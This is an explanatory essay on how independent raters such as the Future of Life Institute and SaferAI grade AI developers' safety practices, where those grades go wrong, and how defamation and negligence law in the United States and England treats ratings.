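# How ratings of AI developers are corrected, contested and defended in court

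## How AI safety ratings are made, and how they can be wrong

AI safety ratings are scores, grades or rankings that independent organisations publish about companies developing advanced AI. They cover a company's conduct, such as how it tests a model before release and what it has promised to do if one proves dangerous. The organisation is the rater and the company is the rated party, whether or not the company agreed to take part.

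A grade can be wrong, and even a correct grade can lead to a lawsuit. Credit bureaus, credit rating agencies and hospital graders have all faced both problems. Courts and legislatures have set quite different rules for them on what a rater owes the party it grades and how much legal protection the rater deserves. Which of those rules suit AI ratings depends a good deal on how the ratings are made.

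### The main raters in late 2026

The broadest scheme is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of letter grades that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, issues twice a year. In its two-page summary of the index, FLI lists "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" as an aim.

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, focuses more narrowly on companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will identify and contain catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. For each of the 780 individual scores, they published the supporting quotation, their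 reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can see exactly what to dispute.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers disclose about their models, not how safe the models are. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the Stanford team wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Stanford has let companies contest draft scores before publication. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, publicly tracks changes to AI companies' policies and whether the companies keep their safety commitments.

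These raters use one another's work. FLI takes the structure of its safety-framework domain from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence when compiling its own. It also draws on Stanford's safety benchmarks and on AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's tracker of companies' safety research. One rater can therefore repeat another's mistake, and a company that gets the first rater to correct it may still have to ask the second to do the same.

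### The Summer 2026 Index, step by step

FLI begins with indicators. An indicator is one practice or fact about a company, for example whether it pays outsiders to find flaws in its models, or whether it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Summer 2026 edition has 37. FLI kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their systems. The indicators fall into six domains of unequal size:

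- risk assessment (6 indicators)
- current harms (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety, meaning plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (4)
- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10)

Each domain counts for a sixth of the final score. If reviewers weighed the indicators inside a domain equally, one governance indicator would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing.

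To choose which companies to rate, the Future of Life Institute consulted a public leaderboard of AI models as it stood on 11 April 2026, considered which developers were still investing in frontier systems, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

FLI then gathered evidence until 3 June. On 20 April it emailed the companies a survey, mostly multiple choice, on matters they seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of unreleased models. Companies could skip questions, and FLI told them it would publish their answers in full after grading. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. The rest of the evidence came from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and the press. FLI concedes that it cannot check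 what companies claim about themselves and "must assume official reports are truthful".

Seven outside reviewers, all volunteers, did the grading. Most are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of Montreal; one, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gave each company a letter grade in the domains within their expertise. FLI supplied a written scale for every domain. On information sharing, for instance, a D means a company "rarely discloses meaningful information". FLI set no weights for the indicators, so a reviewer could treat one as decisive and ignore another.

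The letters convert to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The average of the reviewers' grades in a domain is the domain score, and the overall score is the plain average of the six:

overall score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) required grades from at least three reviewers for each domain score. FLI's description of the summer edition's method includes no such minimum.

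The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not describe showing a company its draft evidence or draft grades at any point in this sequence. The survey is the company's only formal chance to give its side, and it comes before the company knows what other evidence FLI has collected about it. The schedule also left no time for companies to check the evidence, because FLI sent it to reviewers on the day it stopped collecting it. FLI may well have had informal exchanges with some companies. After publication, a company can write to an address on FLI's website for "feedback and corrections". FLI sets no deadline for replying, does not say who decides on corrections, and does not promise to publish those it makes.

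Answering the survey also counts towards a company's grade, as one of the ten information-sharing indicators. A company that doesn't answer loses credit on that indicator, and may lose more wherever its answers would have filled a gap in the evidence. FLI therefore grades companies partly on whether they cooperate with FLI, though it has a decent reason, since willingness to answer questions about safety is a kind of transparency.

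### Five kinds of error

A rating can include a wrong fact, rely on an outdated one, treat missing data as bad conduct, make a judgment that the company disputes, or contain an error in arithmetic or method. The Summer 2026 Index and SaferAI's ratings provide at least a plausible example of each.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) may have given its reviewers a wrong fact about Google DeepMind. When FLI's survey asked how far each company had put its safety framework into practice, Google DeepMind answered "fully implemented", but the grading sheet FLI sent to the reviewers listed the company as "implementation in progress". The sheet matches the survey for the other four companies that replied. FLI gives no reason for the difference. It may have found Google DeepMind's claim too generous, but a copying mistake or an entry left over from an earlier edition seems at least as likely. The reviewers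 also had the survey answers, so the entry may not have changed any grades, but Google DeepMind could have quickly pointed out the discrepancy if it had seen the sheet.

The facts behind a rating also go out of date within weeks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence for the December 2025 edition of its index on 8 November, and by publication Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a newer model than the one covered, as FLI acknowledged in a note. For the summer edition, reviewers assessed Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.5, but before the index appeared in July, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 Sol. In the evidence on DeepSeek, the risk assessment sheet covers V4, the information sharing sheet covers V3.2, and a background note on Chinese regulation still refers to R1. A clearly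 dated rating is not false just because the facts have since changed, but most people who see a grade will never learn when the evidence was collected.

Missing data is harder to interpret, because a company may follow a practice without documenting it. SaferAI gives a practice 0% when a company's framework does not mention it, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0% on internal audit, but some of those seven may have auditors who look at safety and never wrote it down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. They assess the documents because written commitments are what outsiders can hold a company to. A 0% score is therefore accurate about the framework, but it is a mistake to read it as a finding about what the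 company does.

This problem affects the Future of Life Institute's grades more directly, since they are meant to measure conduct. The institute reports that on governance the grades of the lower-ranked companies "turned largely on absence of evidence", and that its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret it. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F, although some reviewers noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, one step higher, although reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation. That order is defensible, because a company with no channel for complaints will tend to produce no reported complaints, so a clean record proves little. But readers can't tell from the grade whether an F reflects lack of evidence or misconduct. Grading missing evidence this way is a form of what statisticians call imputation, which means filling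 a gap in the data with an assigned value, and zero is about as severe a value as a rater can assign.

No document would settle some disagreements about ratings. Mistral, which came last, objected that FLI's approach penalises developers who release their models openly. In a statement to Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argued that businesses using open models can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe is itself a risk. FLI's reviewers had faulted Mistral for dismissing the risks of frontier AI and for weak benchmark results. Axios also noted that several panel members are prominent for their worries about advanced AI, and FLI accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. The choice of indicators is open to the same complaint. One indicator records whether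 a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. Among the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive has signed it. People disagree about whether refusing to sign is bad conduct, and a different panel might have graded several companies differently without either panel being wrong.

### The arithmetic of a small error

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) printed two different overall grades for OpenAI in the same report. The company's score of 2.28 is a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the results chapter. FLI's scale puts a C at 2.0 and a C+ at 2.3, but FLI does not state how it grades scores in between, so it is unclear which grade is wrong. The scale on FLI's website does not resolve this because it has only whole letter grades.

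The C is right by FLI's own practice, and the C+ in the text is the mistake. All nine overall grades from the summer and all eight from the previous winter fit a rule of rounding down, in which a company earns a letter only when its score reaches that letter's value. Two winter grades are good tests of this rule. OpenAI's 2.31 earned a C+, and Alibaba Cloud's 0.98, just short of a D, earned a D-. The choice of rule matters more than the mistake in the text, as rounding each score to the nearest letter would show.

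| Company | Score | Grade on the scorecard | Grade under rounding to the nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If grades were not rounded down, six of the nine companies would go up a step. Two of FLI's headline findings would no longer hold: that no company scored above a C+, and that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Rounding down is a reasonable rule, but leaving it unstated is a problem because companies cannot use it to check their grades.

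Suppose a rater corrects an error and one domain score rises by 0.3, the gap between a C and a C+. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so it rises by 0.3 / 6 = 0.05. A change that small can alter a company's grade. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, so a rise of 0.12 in one domain would have been enough. A single reviewer could have produced that rise by raising OpenAI a full letter if all seven reviewers graded the domain, or from a C+ to a B- if three did. Other companies were also close to a different grade. Anthropic was 0.04 below a B-, xAI was 0.05 below a passing grade, and Google DeepMind, at 2.01, would have dropped to a C- if it had lost slightly more than 0.06 in one domain.

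Comparisons over time have the same problem. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, and the scorecard marks this with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but has no arrow because its letter grade stayed the same. Between editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and FLI added its two new indicators. Any of these changes could account for a shift of 0.03, even if OpenAI's behaviour stayed the same.

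Outsiders cannot rerun the calculation because the scorecard gives domain results as letters, which leave out the fractions in the underlying scores. Averaging OpenAI's six letters gives 2.10, well below its overall score of 2.28. People outside FLI also cannot tell whether correcting a single entry in a grading sheet would have changed a reviewer's grade.

### What a company would have to prove in court

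A company that wants a court to declare a grade false will usually first consider defamation, the law of injury to reputation. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, outlines four elements that the claimant must prove.

1. A false statement of fact about the claimant that would damage its reputation. "The company has no whistleblowing policy" can be true or false. A statement that nobody could prove false is protected opinion and cannot support a claim in the United States, and whether a letter grade falls on that side of the line is a large question in itself.
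2. Publication, which only means that the statement reached someone other than the claimant. A web page is plenty.
3. Fault. An ordinary private claimant must usually show at least negligence. A public figure must show actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Judges would probably treat the largest AI developers as public figures, at least in disputes about AI safety.
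4. Harm, such as lost customers or investment, although for some kinds of statement courts presume it. The harm has to come from the false part. OpenAI would have to show what it lost by having a C instead of a C+, which is a good deal harder than showing that poor safety grades are bad for business.

In England and Wales, the publisher has to prove that its statement was true, which helps claimants. But since the Defamation Act 2013, a company that sues must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss. In Australia, most commercial companies with ten or more employees cannot sue for defamation.

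To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the rater owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused it loss. Duty is usually the hardest of these to establish, because courts are reluctant to make people pay for purely financial losses they cause to strangers. Somebody who relied on the rating, such as an investor, is often a more natural claimant than the company that was rated.

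Consumer-protection law prohibits statements in trade or commerce that are likely to mislead buyers. A literally true statement can therefore break the law, and in many cases the claimant need not prove that the rater meant to deceive anyone. Hospitals in Florida used this kind of law against the Leapfrog Group, which grades hospitals on safety. The difficulty for an AI company is showing that a rating is commercial. These laws apply most securely to speech that proposes or promotes a sale, and a nonprofit that gives its grades away can argue that it is selling nothing.

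## The case that a rating is protected opinion

American raters who are sued usually argue that a rating is an opinion. Moody's has won with this argument, as have a website that scores lawyers, a firm that grades charter airlines and a company that ranks software vendors. They argue that a rating is a judgment or prediction about a public matter, and that courts should not decide whether it is right.

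The best reason to treat a rating as protected opinion is that a jury has nothing to check it against, whereas it can check whether somebody was arrested. If OpenAI sued the Future of Life Institute (FLI) over its C, the jury would have to decide how much good model testing makes up for a weak whistleblowing policy, a question FLI leaves to each of its reviewers. A verdict for OpenAI would replace the reviewers' weights with the jury's. Predictions would be even harder to judge, because nobody yet knows whether any company's plan for controlling superhuman AI will work. Damages would also lead other raters to soften their grades, including the ones that were right, even though people who dislike a grade can respond by publishing a better one.

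### From fault to opinion

The defence began with the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 from the newspaper over a civil-rights advertisement that contained several small factual errors. The Court threw out the award because people who must guarantee every fact will say less. It held that a public official has to prove actual malice, and it soon extended the rule to public figures.

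*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) arose after a magazine falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a communist. The Supreme Court let states choose their own standard for defamation claims by private people like him, as long as they required some fault. It also remarked that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea". For the next sixteen years, many lower courts read that line as exempting all opinions from defamation claims.

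The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc.* (2007) that actual malice depends on whether the publisher seriously doubted the statement, not on whether a prudent person would have checked it. Ill will has little to do with it. Failing to investigate is not enough to prove actual malice, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. The claimant must prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

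*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) applied the actual malice standard to a product review. *Consumer Reports* had written that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that they wandered only along the wall between the two speakers, and that the engineer responsible for the review must have known it. Bose won at trial but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court that the engineer's inaccurate wording did not prove he knew it was false when the magazine printed it. The Court also told appeals judges to examine the whole record for themselves in such cases. Bose had accepted that it needed to prove actual malice, so the Court never squarely decided whether that standard covers product disparagement, the claim for false statements about goods, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out.

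All three decisions concern fault, and they help a rater who got a fact wrong. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) concerns whether a statement can be proved false at all. An Ohio sports columnist had written that anyone at a wrestling meet knew in his heart that the coach later lied about it under oath. The newspaper called this opinion, but the Supreme Court refused to create a blanket exemption for opinion, because "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" does as much harm as "John Jones is a liar" and implies that the speaker knows facts to back it up. A court could check whether the coach had lied by comparing his testimony with other evidence.

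Under the two-part test from *Milkovich*, a claim fails unless a reasonable reader would take the statement to assert or imply a fact about the claimant, and that fact could be proved false. If the claim fails this test, the publisher's care or state of mind makes no difference. Legal scholar Kathryn Dix Sowle calls statements that fail the test "evaluative" opinions and those that meet it "deductive" opinions. For example, "This company's safety plan is weak" is evaluative, while "This company must have hidden its test results" is deductive, even if the speaker adds "in my view".

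The rule covers matters of public concern, which AI safety surely is. The Court had given less protection to a confidential credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). *Milkovich* involved a newspaper, while AI raters are mostly nonprofits and universities, but that difference probably doesn't matter. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told the House Financial Services Committee that the law generally protects speakers equally, whether or not they belong to the media.

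### Two lawsuits against Moody's

The best-known application of *Milkovich* to ratings is the Tenth Circuit's *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc.* (1999). In October 1993 the Colorado district was selling bonds to refinance its debt. It had used Moody's for ratings before but this time hired two other agencies. Less than two hours into the sale, with orders in for nearly all the bonds, Moody's told its subscribers that the outlook for the district's debt was "negative". It cited "ongoing financial pressures", due in part to state underfunding and a new constitutional limit on taxes. Dow Jones repeated the comment within minutes. Orders stopped, several buyers cancelled, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate, at a net cost of $769,000.

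The district alleged that Moody's was punishing it for using other rating agencies, and that the latest financial information it had sent Moody's was more than a year old. The court assumed all of this was true and still dismissed the case before trial. It reasoned that creditworthiness depends on how an analyst weighs many factors. One analyst might stress the tax limit and another rising property values, and neither would have made a factual mistake. The district accepted that the two pressures Moody's named were real. It argued that the words "in part" implied there were others, but it could not say what they were.

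The complaint about old information failed for a similar reason. The district never claimed that the information was out of date on the two factors Moody's had named, and the note was too vague for readers to infer any particular outdated fact. An AI company that objects to old evidence would therefore need to point to a specific statement that was false when the rater published it. Objecting that the rating covered an older model would not be enough if the rater said which model it had assessed.

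Moody's alleged motive didn't help the district either. The district also sued for interference with its contracts and tried to add antitrust claims, arguing that it was challenging Moody's conduct rather than its speech. But the only conduct at issue was publication. Moody's gave a more benign explanation for publishing, which was that it already rated the district's older debt and owed holders of that debt an analysis, according to Education Week (1996).

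The Tenth Circuit did warn that because Moody's sells its opinions and vouches for their objectivity, it should not escape liability by invoking the word "opinion" if part of a rating is materially false.

The claimant in *Compuware*, a software company, was a Moody's customer that had agreed to pay $225,000 in fees for a rating. In August 2002 Moody's cut that rating by two levels, to junk. Compuware had $270 million in cash and had drawn nothing on its $500 million credit line, but Moody's was worried about Compuware's falling revenues and its lawsuit against IBM, a major partner and customer.

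Compuware lost on both fault and opinion. It offered no good evidence that Moody's doubted its own report. The rating was a "predictive opinion" that rested on a subjective weighing of complex factors, so nobody could prove it false. Compuware also argued that Moody's had broken a contractual duty to do the work carefully. Two of the three judges held that this claim also required actual malice, because it was in substance a negligence claim about speech. They added that an express promise, such as a promise to publish a favourable rating, would still bind a rater.

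Moody's had also given Compuware a chance to respond. It asked about the IBM dispute and received one paragraph containing almost no facts, then sent the company a draft. Compuware's finance chief called the downgrade unjustified, but the only factual correction she requested was to remove the word "Tivoli" from IBM's name, and Moody's removed it. The judges said that offering the draft "greatly diminishes any indicia of actual malice", though they disagreed with the trial judge's view that a company consents to anything in a draft that it doesn't challenge. FLI does not describe showing companies drafts, so it has no similar evidence against a claim of actual malice.

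### Grades for airlines, lawyers and software

The closest precedent for an AI safety grade is the Eighth Circuit's *Aviation Charter, Inc. v. Aviation Research Group/US* (2005), which concerned the safety rating of a charter plane company. The rater, ARGUS, searched public databases for accidents and violations, scored each one from 1 to 10, gave recent events more weight and compared each operator with others of its size. In 2001 it gave Aviation Charter its lowest rating, "Does Not Qualify". The next year, Senator Paul Wellstone and seven others died when one of the company's planes crashed, and the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* reported the rating.

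The court considered each disputed statement separately. Most only repeated ARGUS's rating, which amounted to saying that Aviation Charter had a poor safety record for an operator of its size. ARGUS had drawn on checkable data, but its analysts chose what to prioritise and could override the computer's scores. The court called the rating a subjective interpretation of objective data and held that it was not provably false. ARGUS's president had also said that Aviation Charter had "a history of problems", which was true given its fatal crash, several in-flight emergencies and an unauthorised flight by a drunk student pilot.

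ARGUS got one fact wrong, and the newspaper repeated it. The newspaper reported fifteen federal "enforcement actions" against the company and its affiliates, but nearly all were milder administrative actions, such as warning notices. The court accepted that this was false, but the reporter's next sentence said that most were minor and none had led to a fine. The court concluded that the wrong label could not have hurt the company's reputation, given a fatal crash and a pilot with a fraud conviction.

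A rating can be protected as opinion even if human analysts don't make each judgment. The website Avvo used a formula to score lawyers from one to ten, and Seattle lawyer John Henry Browne sued over his 5.5. Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the case, *Browne et al v. Avvo Inc et al*, in 2007. Avvo had apparently let a recent disciplinary admonition outweigh much of Browne's 35 years of experience, which Lasnik thought debatable but "virtually impossible to prove wrong". Goldman, in *Avvo Wins Big in Ratings Lawsuit*, read the decision to mean that scores remain opinions even when software produces them. That makes sense, since somebody had to choose the formula. The lawyers' consumer-protection claim failed partly because Avvo's ratings were free, an issue that also matters in the Florida hospitals' case against Leapfrog.

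The Connecticut Supreme Court's decision in *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2020) has the fullest survey of these cases. Gartner publishes "Magic Quadrant" charts that sort technology vendors into leaders, challengers, visionaries and niche players. It also sells consulting to some of those vendors, but NetScout, a network-monitoring company, bought none. An early draft of the 2014 chart placed NetScout among the leaders. The day after that draft circulated, NetScout declined a day of consulting. Two days later, a Gartner analyst told colleagues he had "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control", and NetScout ended up well inside the challengers' square.

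NetScout alleged that Gartner was selling good rankings. NetScout's expert found a link between spending and rank only by ignoring the two vendors that spent the most, which had ranked no better than NetScout. Almost every vendor's position had worsened as the analysts adjusted the data. The court found no credible evidence of the scheme, and it treated Gartner's claims to be objective and unbiased as puffery, or vague self-praise that no sensible buyer relies on. It left open the possibility that a demonstrably false claim of objectivity might sometimes matter.

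The higher court also held that all of Gartner's written comments were opinion. The trial judge had thought some of them factual, including that challengers were "struggling to deal with new technical demands". To sort fact from opinion, the higher court considered what readers expect in that setting, whether the wording sounds like evaluation, and whether anyone could verify the statement. It added that in ratings cases, courts look at whether the rater used discretion in weighing the data, whether its terms are abstract, and whether it defined them.

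Courts taking this approach have tended to treat letter grades as opinion. The court cited a Missouri appeals court that treated a Better Business Bureau's C for a remodelling company as opinion, a close precedent for an AI safety grade. But defining a term can make it testable. Missouri's highest court protected the Humane Society's phrase "puppy mill" when the group had not defined it. FLI's description of a D on information sharing, that a company "rarely discloses meaningful information", is vague enough to be protected. SaferAI's 0% is more exact. It means that a framework does not mention a practice, which anyone can check by reading the framework.

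### When the test itself is rigged

Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, rated the Suzuki Samurai "Not Acceptable" in 1988 because it tipped up in a test of emergency steering. The magazine mentioned the rating again in its 60th anniversary issue in 1996, and Suzuki sued for product disparagement. According to Suzuki's evidence, the testers had changed the course after the car stayed upright through dozens of runs. A trial judge dismissed the suit. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in California, revived it by two votes to one in 2002 and reached the same result in its amended opinions in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2003). Judge A. Wallace Tashima wrote that a jury could find that Consumers Union had "sought to produce a predetermined result", as quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

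"Not Acceptable" might have been opinion on its own, but a test report also includes a factual claim about how a product performed under certain conditions. If the tester arranged the conditions to get that result, the report is misleading about a fact, and the tester knows it. Suzuki therefore had evidence of both falsity and actual malice, which the claimants against Moody's and Gartner lacked.

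The ruling alarmed people who test products. Judge Ferguson, dissenting in *Suzuki*, warned that the majority was intruding on speech about consumer protection and public safety. When the court later refused to rehear the case, eleven of its judges signed a dissent. The Washington Legal Foundation had filed a brief for Suzuki, and its *Suzuki Motors Corp. v. Consumers Union* welcomed the decision as a victory for businesses that want to protect their reputations from false reports.

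In a Supreme Court brief that Consumer Reports (2013) later put online, Consumers Union argued that the First Amendment exists partly to spare speakers unnecessary trials, and that a publisher who has to go through one has already lost that protection. Anti-SLAPP laws address the same concern. The Court declined to hear the case in November 2003, more than seven years after Suzuki sued. The two sides then settled (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit*), so no jury decided whether the test was rigged.

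The decision matters most to AI raters who run their own tests. Suppose a rater kept rewording its prompts until one company's model gave dangerous instructions, used the standard wording for everyone else, and published the results as a like-for-like comparison. Calling the final score an opinion would give the rater little defense. A hard test is fine if the rater uses it on every model and describes it accurately.

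### Taking one AI grade apart

Alibaba Cloud's D- for governance in FLI's Summer 2026 index shows which parts of a grade a company could sue over. FLI's reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation. Nothing suggests their account was wrong, but suppose Alibaba Cloud could prove it was.

| Part of the grade | What it conveys | Could anyone prove it false? | Could it support a suit? |
|---|---|---|---|
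| The letter | Governance at Alibaba Cloud merits a D- | No | No |
| The stated reason | Retaliation counts against a company's governance | No, this is a matter of weight | Only if it implies further damaging facts that FLI keeps to itself |
| The factual premise | Alibaba Cloud retaliated against someone | Yes | Yes, with proof of harm and of actual malice |

Alibaba Cloud would do best to sue over the retaliation claim rather than the D-. That claim is specific and damaging, and a court could determine whether it is true. The company would still have to prove fault. If FLI had relied on a credible published account and had no reason to doubt it, Alibaba Cloud would probably lose. Its chances would be much better if it had sent FLI convincing evidence and FLI had then published the claim without looking at it.

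FLI's mismatched entry on Google DeepMind's safety framework would make a weaker case. If FLI wrote "implementation in progress" to record the company's survey answer, the entry is false. If FLI meant the phrase as its own view of the company's progress, the entry is closer to opinion. Google DeepMind would struggle to show that so mild a phrase harmed it, much as Aviation Charter struggled with "enforcement actions". FLI had the correct answer on file, which looks bad, but a copying mistake is at most negligence. Repeating the entry in the next edition after the company had pointed out the mistake would be harder to excuse.

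An arithmetic error is harder to defend as opinion than a judgment about what grade a company deserves, because whether a grade follows from the rater's own published formula is a question of fact. None of these decisions depended on a miscalculation. If a company's published scores averaged 2.4 and the rater's stated rule was that 2.3 earns a C+, the company could plausibly say that a printed C was false. But FLI never stated its rounding rule, so OpenAI would have struggled to prove that either of its two printed grades was the wrong one.

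### Why it helps to disclose the facts

In American law, under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an opinion can support a defamation claim only if it implies undisclosed defamatory facts. An F published alone may lead readers to assume that the rater knows something terrible, but if the rater also publishes its evidence, they can see that the F is one interpretation of it and can disagree. The Tenth Circuit cited a television report that called a product a "scam" and a book review that accused an author of "sloppy journalism". The broadcaster and the reviewer both won because they had given the facts behind the insult.

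FLI explained that grades like Z.ai's F on governance were based largely on missing evidence. That explanation makes it much less reasonable to infer misconduct from the F, as a reader might if they saw the grade alone. A court would normally read the grade and the explanation together, even though many people will see only the scorecard.

A rating can be protected opinion even if the rater does not disclose everything behind it. Avvo kept its weights secret and won, because consumers could see the information it had used and its site called the scores assessments. FLI's decision to keep individual reviewers' grades confidential is probably safe for the same reason. Relying on confidential sources is riskier. If a rater said it had interviewed employees, gave the company an F and declined to describe what they had said, readers would infer that the employees had revealed something serious,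 and a court could treat that inference as a factual claim.

Disclosing the facts behind a rating does not protect the rater if those facts are incorrect or incomplete, because under *Milkovich* the opinion can still imply something false. SaferAI publishes its evidence for every score, which gives companies more statements that they could prove false but also makes its judgments about those facts very hard to attack.

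English law requires disclosure for the defence of honest opinion. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the publisher must have indicated, at least in general terms, what the opinion was based on, and an honest person could have held it on facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if the claimant shows that the publisher did not actually hold the opinion. American law gives publishers more protection. In a later case under Missouri law, the Eighth Circuit said that opinions cannot support a claim even if the speaker is malicious or insincere.

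### Careless raters get the same protection

A rater can call its grades opinions whether it spent months reading safety frameworks or guessed. The lawyers who sued Avvo said its system had scored a lawyer in prison for conspiracy above two Supreme Court justices, according to the ABA Journal's *10-Rated Lawyer Wins Dismissal of Suit Against Lawyer-Ranking Website*. Judge Lasnik called the rating of lawyers "ludicrous" but still dismissed their case. In *Compuware*, Judge John Rogers agreed that the defamation claim should fail but dissented on the contract claim. He wrote that under the majority's rule, Moody's could base a rating on anything as long as it acted without malice, and a customer who had paid for the rating would have no recourse.

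A vague rating is also easier to defend as opinion. "Negative outlook" was protected partly because it gave investors so little information. Raters who explain their ratings precisely give claimants more to challenge.

Defenders of the doctrine accept that some bad ratings will go unpunished. The Tenth Circuit quoted one of them, Gregory Husisian, who argued that courts should require at least recklessness, because agencies that could be sued for ordinary carelessness would publish less. He would rely on "the market and competition" to keep them careful. Defenders can add that complaints about carelessness are often complaints about the rating itself. Compuware said that Moody's had investigated badly, but much of its case was that Moody's should have given more weight to Compuware's healthy balance sheet. A jury could hardly decide how much weight a careful analyst would give to cash without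 deciding what the rating should have been.

That answer is convincing for weights and predictions but less so for facts, because a court can check whether a rater read the right document without deciding what grade the company deserved. Husisian's trust in the market to discipline raters also looks less justified than it did when he wrote in 1990. The rating agencies kept their dominant position after their grades for mortgage securities collapsed in 2008, and some judges in the lawsuits that followed refused to treat those grades as protected opinion. Competition is unlikely to discipline AI raters much either, because their grades are free and they borrow one another's evidence.

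People listen when AI developers respond to a rating, an advantage most rated parties lack. A lawyer rated 5.5 on Avvo has few ways to reach the clients who saw the rating, but when Mistral came last in FLI's index, Axios printed the company's objections.

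## The case that raters should be liable for careless ratings

In 2007 and 2008, investors lost billions of dollars on securities that the big credit rating agencies had graded triple-A. The losses strengthened the view that a rater should be liable for careless work if it sells a grade or knows that people will rely on the grade when they buy. Accountants and engineers also sell judgments, and they already owe their clients a duty to take care. An engineer who miscalculates the load on a bridge can't escape a negligence claim by calling the design an opinion.

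On this view, a court asks whether the rater had reasonable grounds for its grade, for instance whether anybody had tested the main assumption in its model. The court does not have to decide which grade was right, and a careful rater who turns out to be wrong owes nothing. The argument is most convincing when buyers can't inspect the product themselves and rely on the rater to do it, because a grade given without a proper inspection is worse for them than no grade.

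### A false report to five subscribers

On 26 July 1976 Dun & Bradstreet, which sold confidential reports on businesses, wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont contractor called Greenmoss Builders had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student whom Dun & Bradstreet paid to read court filings had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the company's. Dun & Bradstreet routinely checked such reports with the business, but it didn't check this one.

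Greenmoss's president heard about the report the same day, while discussing a loan with his bank. He phoned Dun & Bradstreet, explained the mistake and asked who else had received the report. The firm sent the five subscribers a correction about a week later but would not tell him who they were. Greenmoss sued for defamation, and a jury awarded it $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

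Dun & Bradstreet objected that *Gertz* had barred punitive damages, and damages that a jury presumes without proof of loss, unless the claimant proved actual malice. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), five of the nine justices held that this bar did not apply and let the award stand. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for three of them, held that the report deserved less protection because it interested only Dun & Bradstreet and the few customers who bought it, who had agreed not to pass it on. A lawsuit over it, he reasoned, could hardly stifle public debate. He also thought people who speak for profit are hard to deter. In a footnote he cited an appeals court's observation that credit reporting thrived even in states that gave it no special defence against libel suits.

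Powell added that the market already rewards accuracy because creditors have no use for false reports, but that depends on who pays for the reports. Dun & Bradstreet's subscribers wanted the truth about Greenmoss, whereas the sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that graded them and benefited when the grades were too high.

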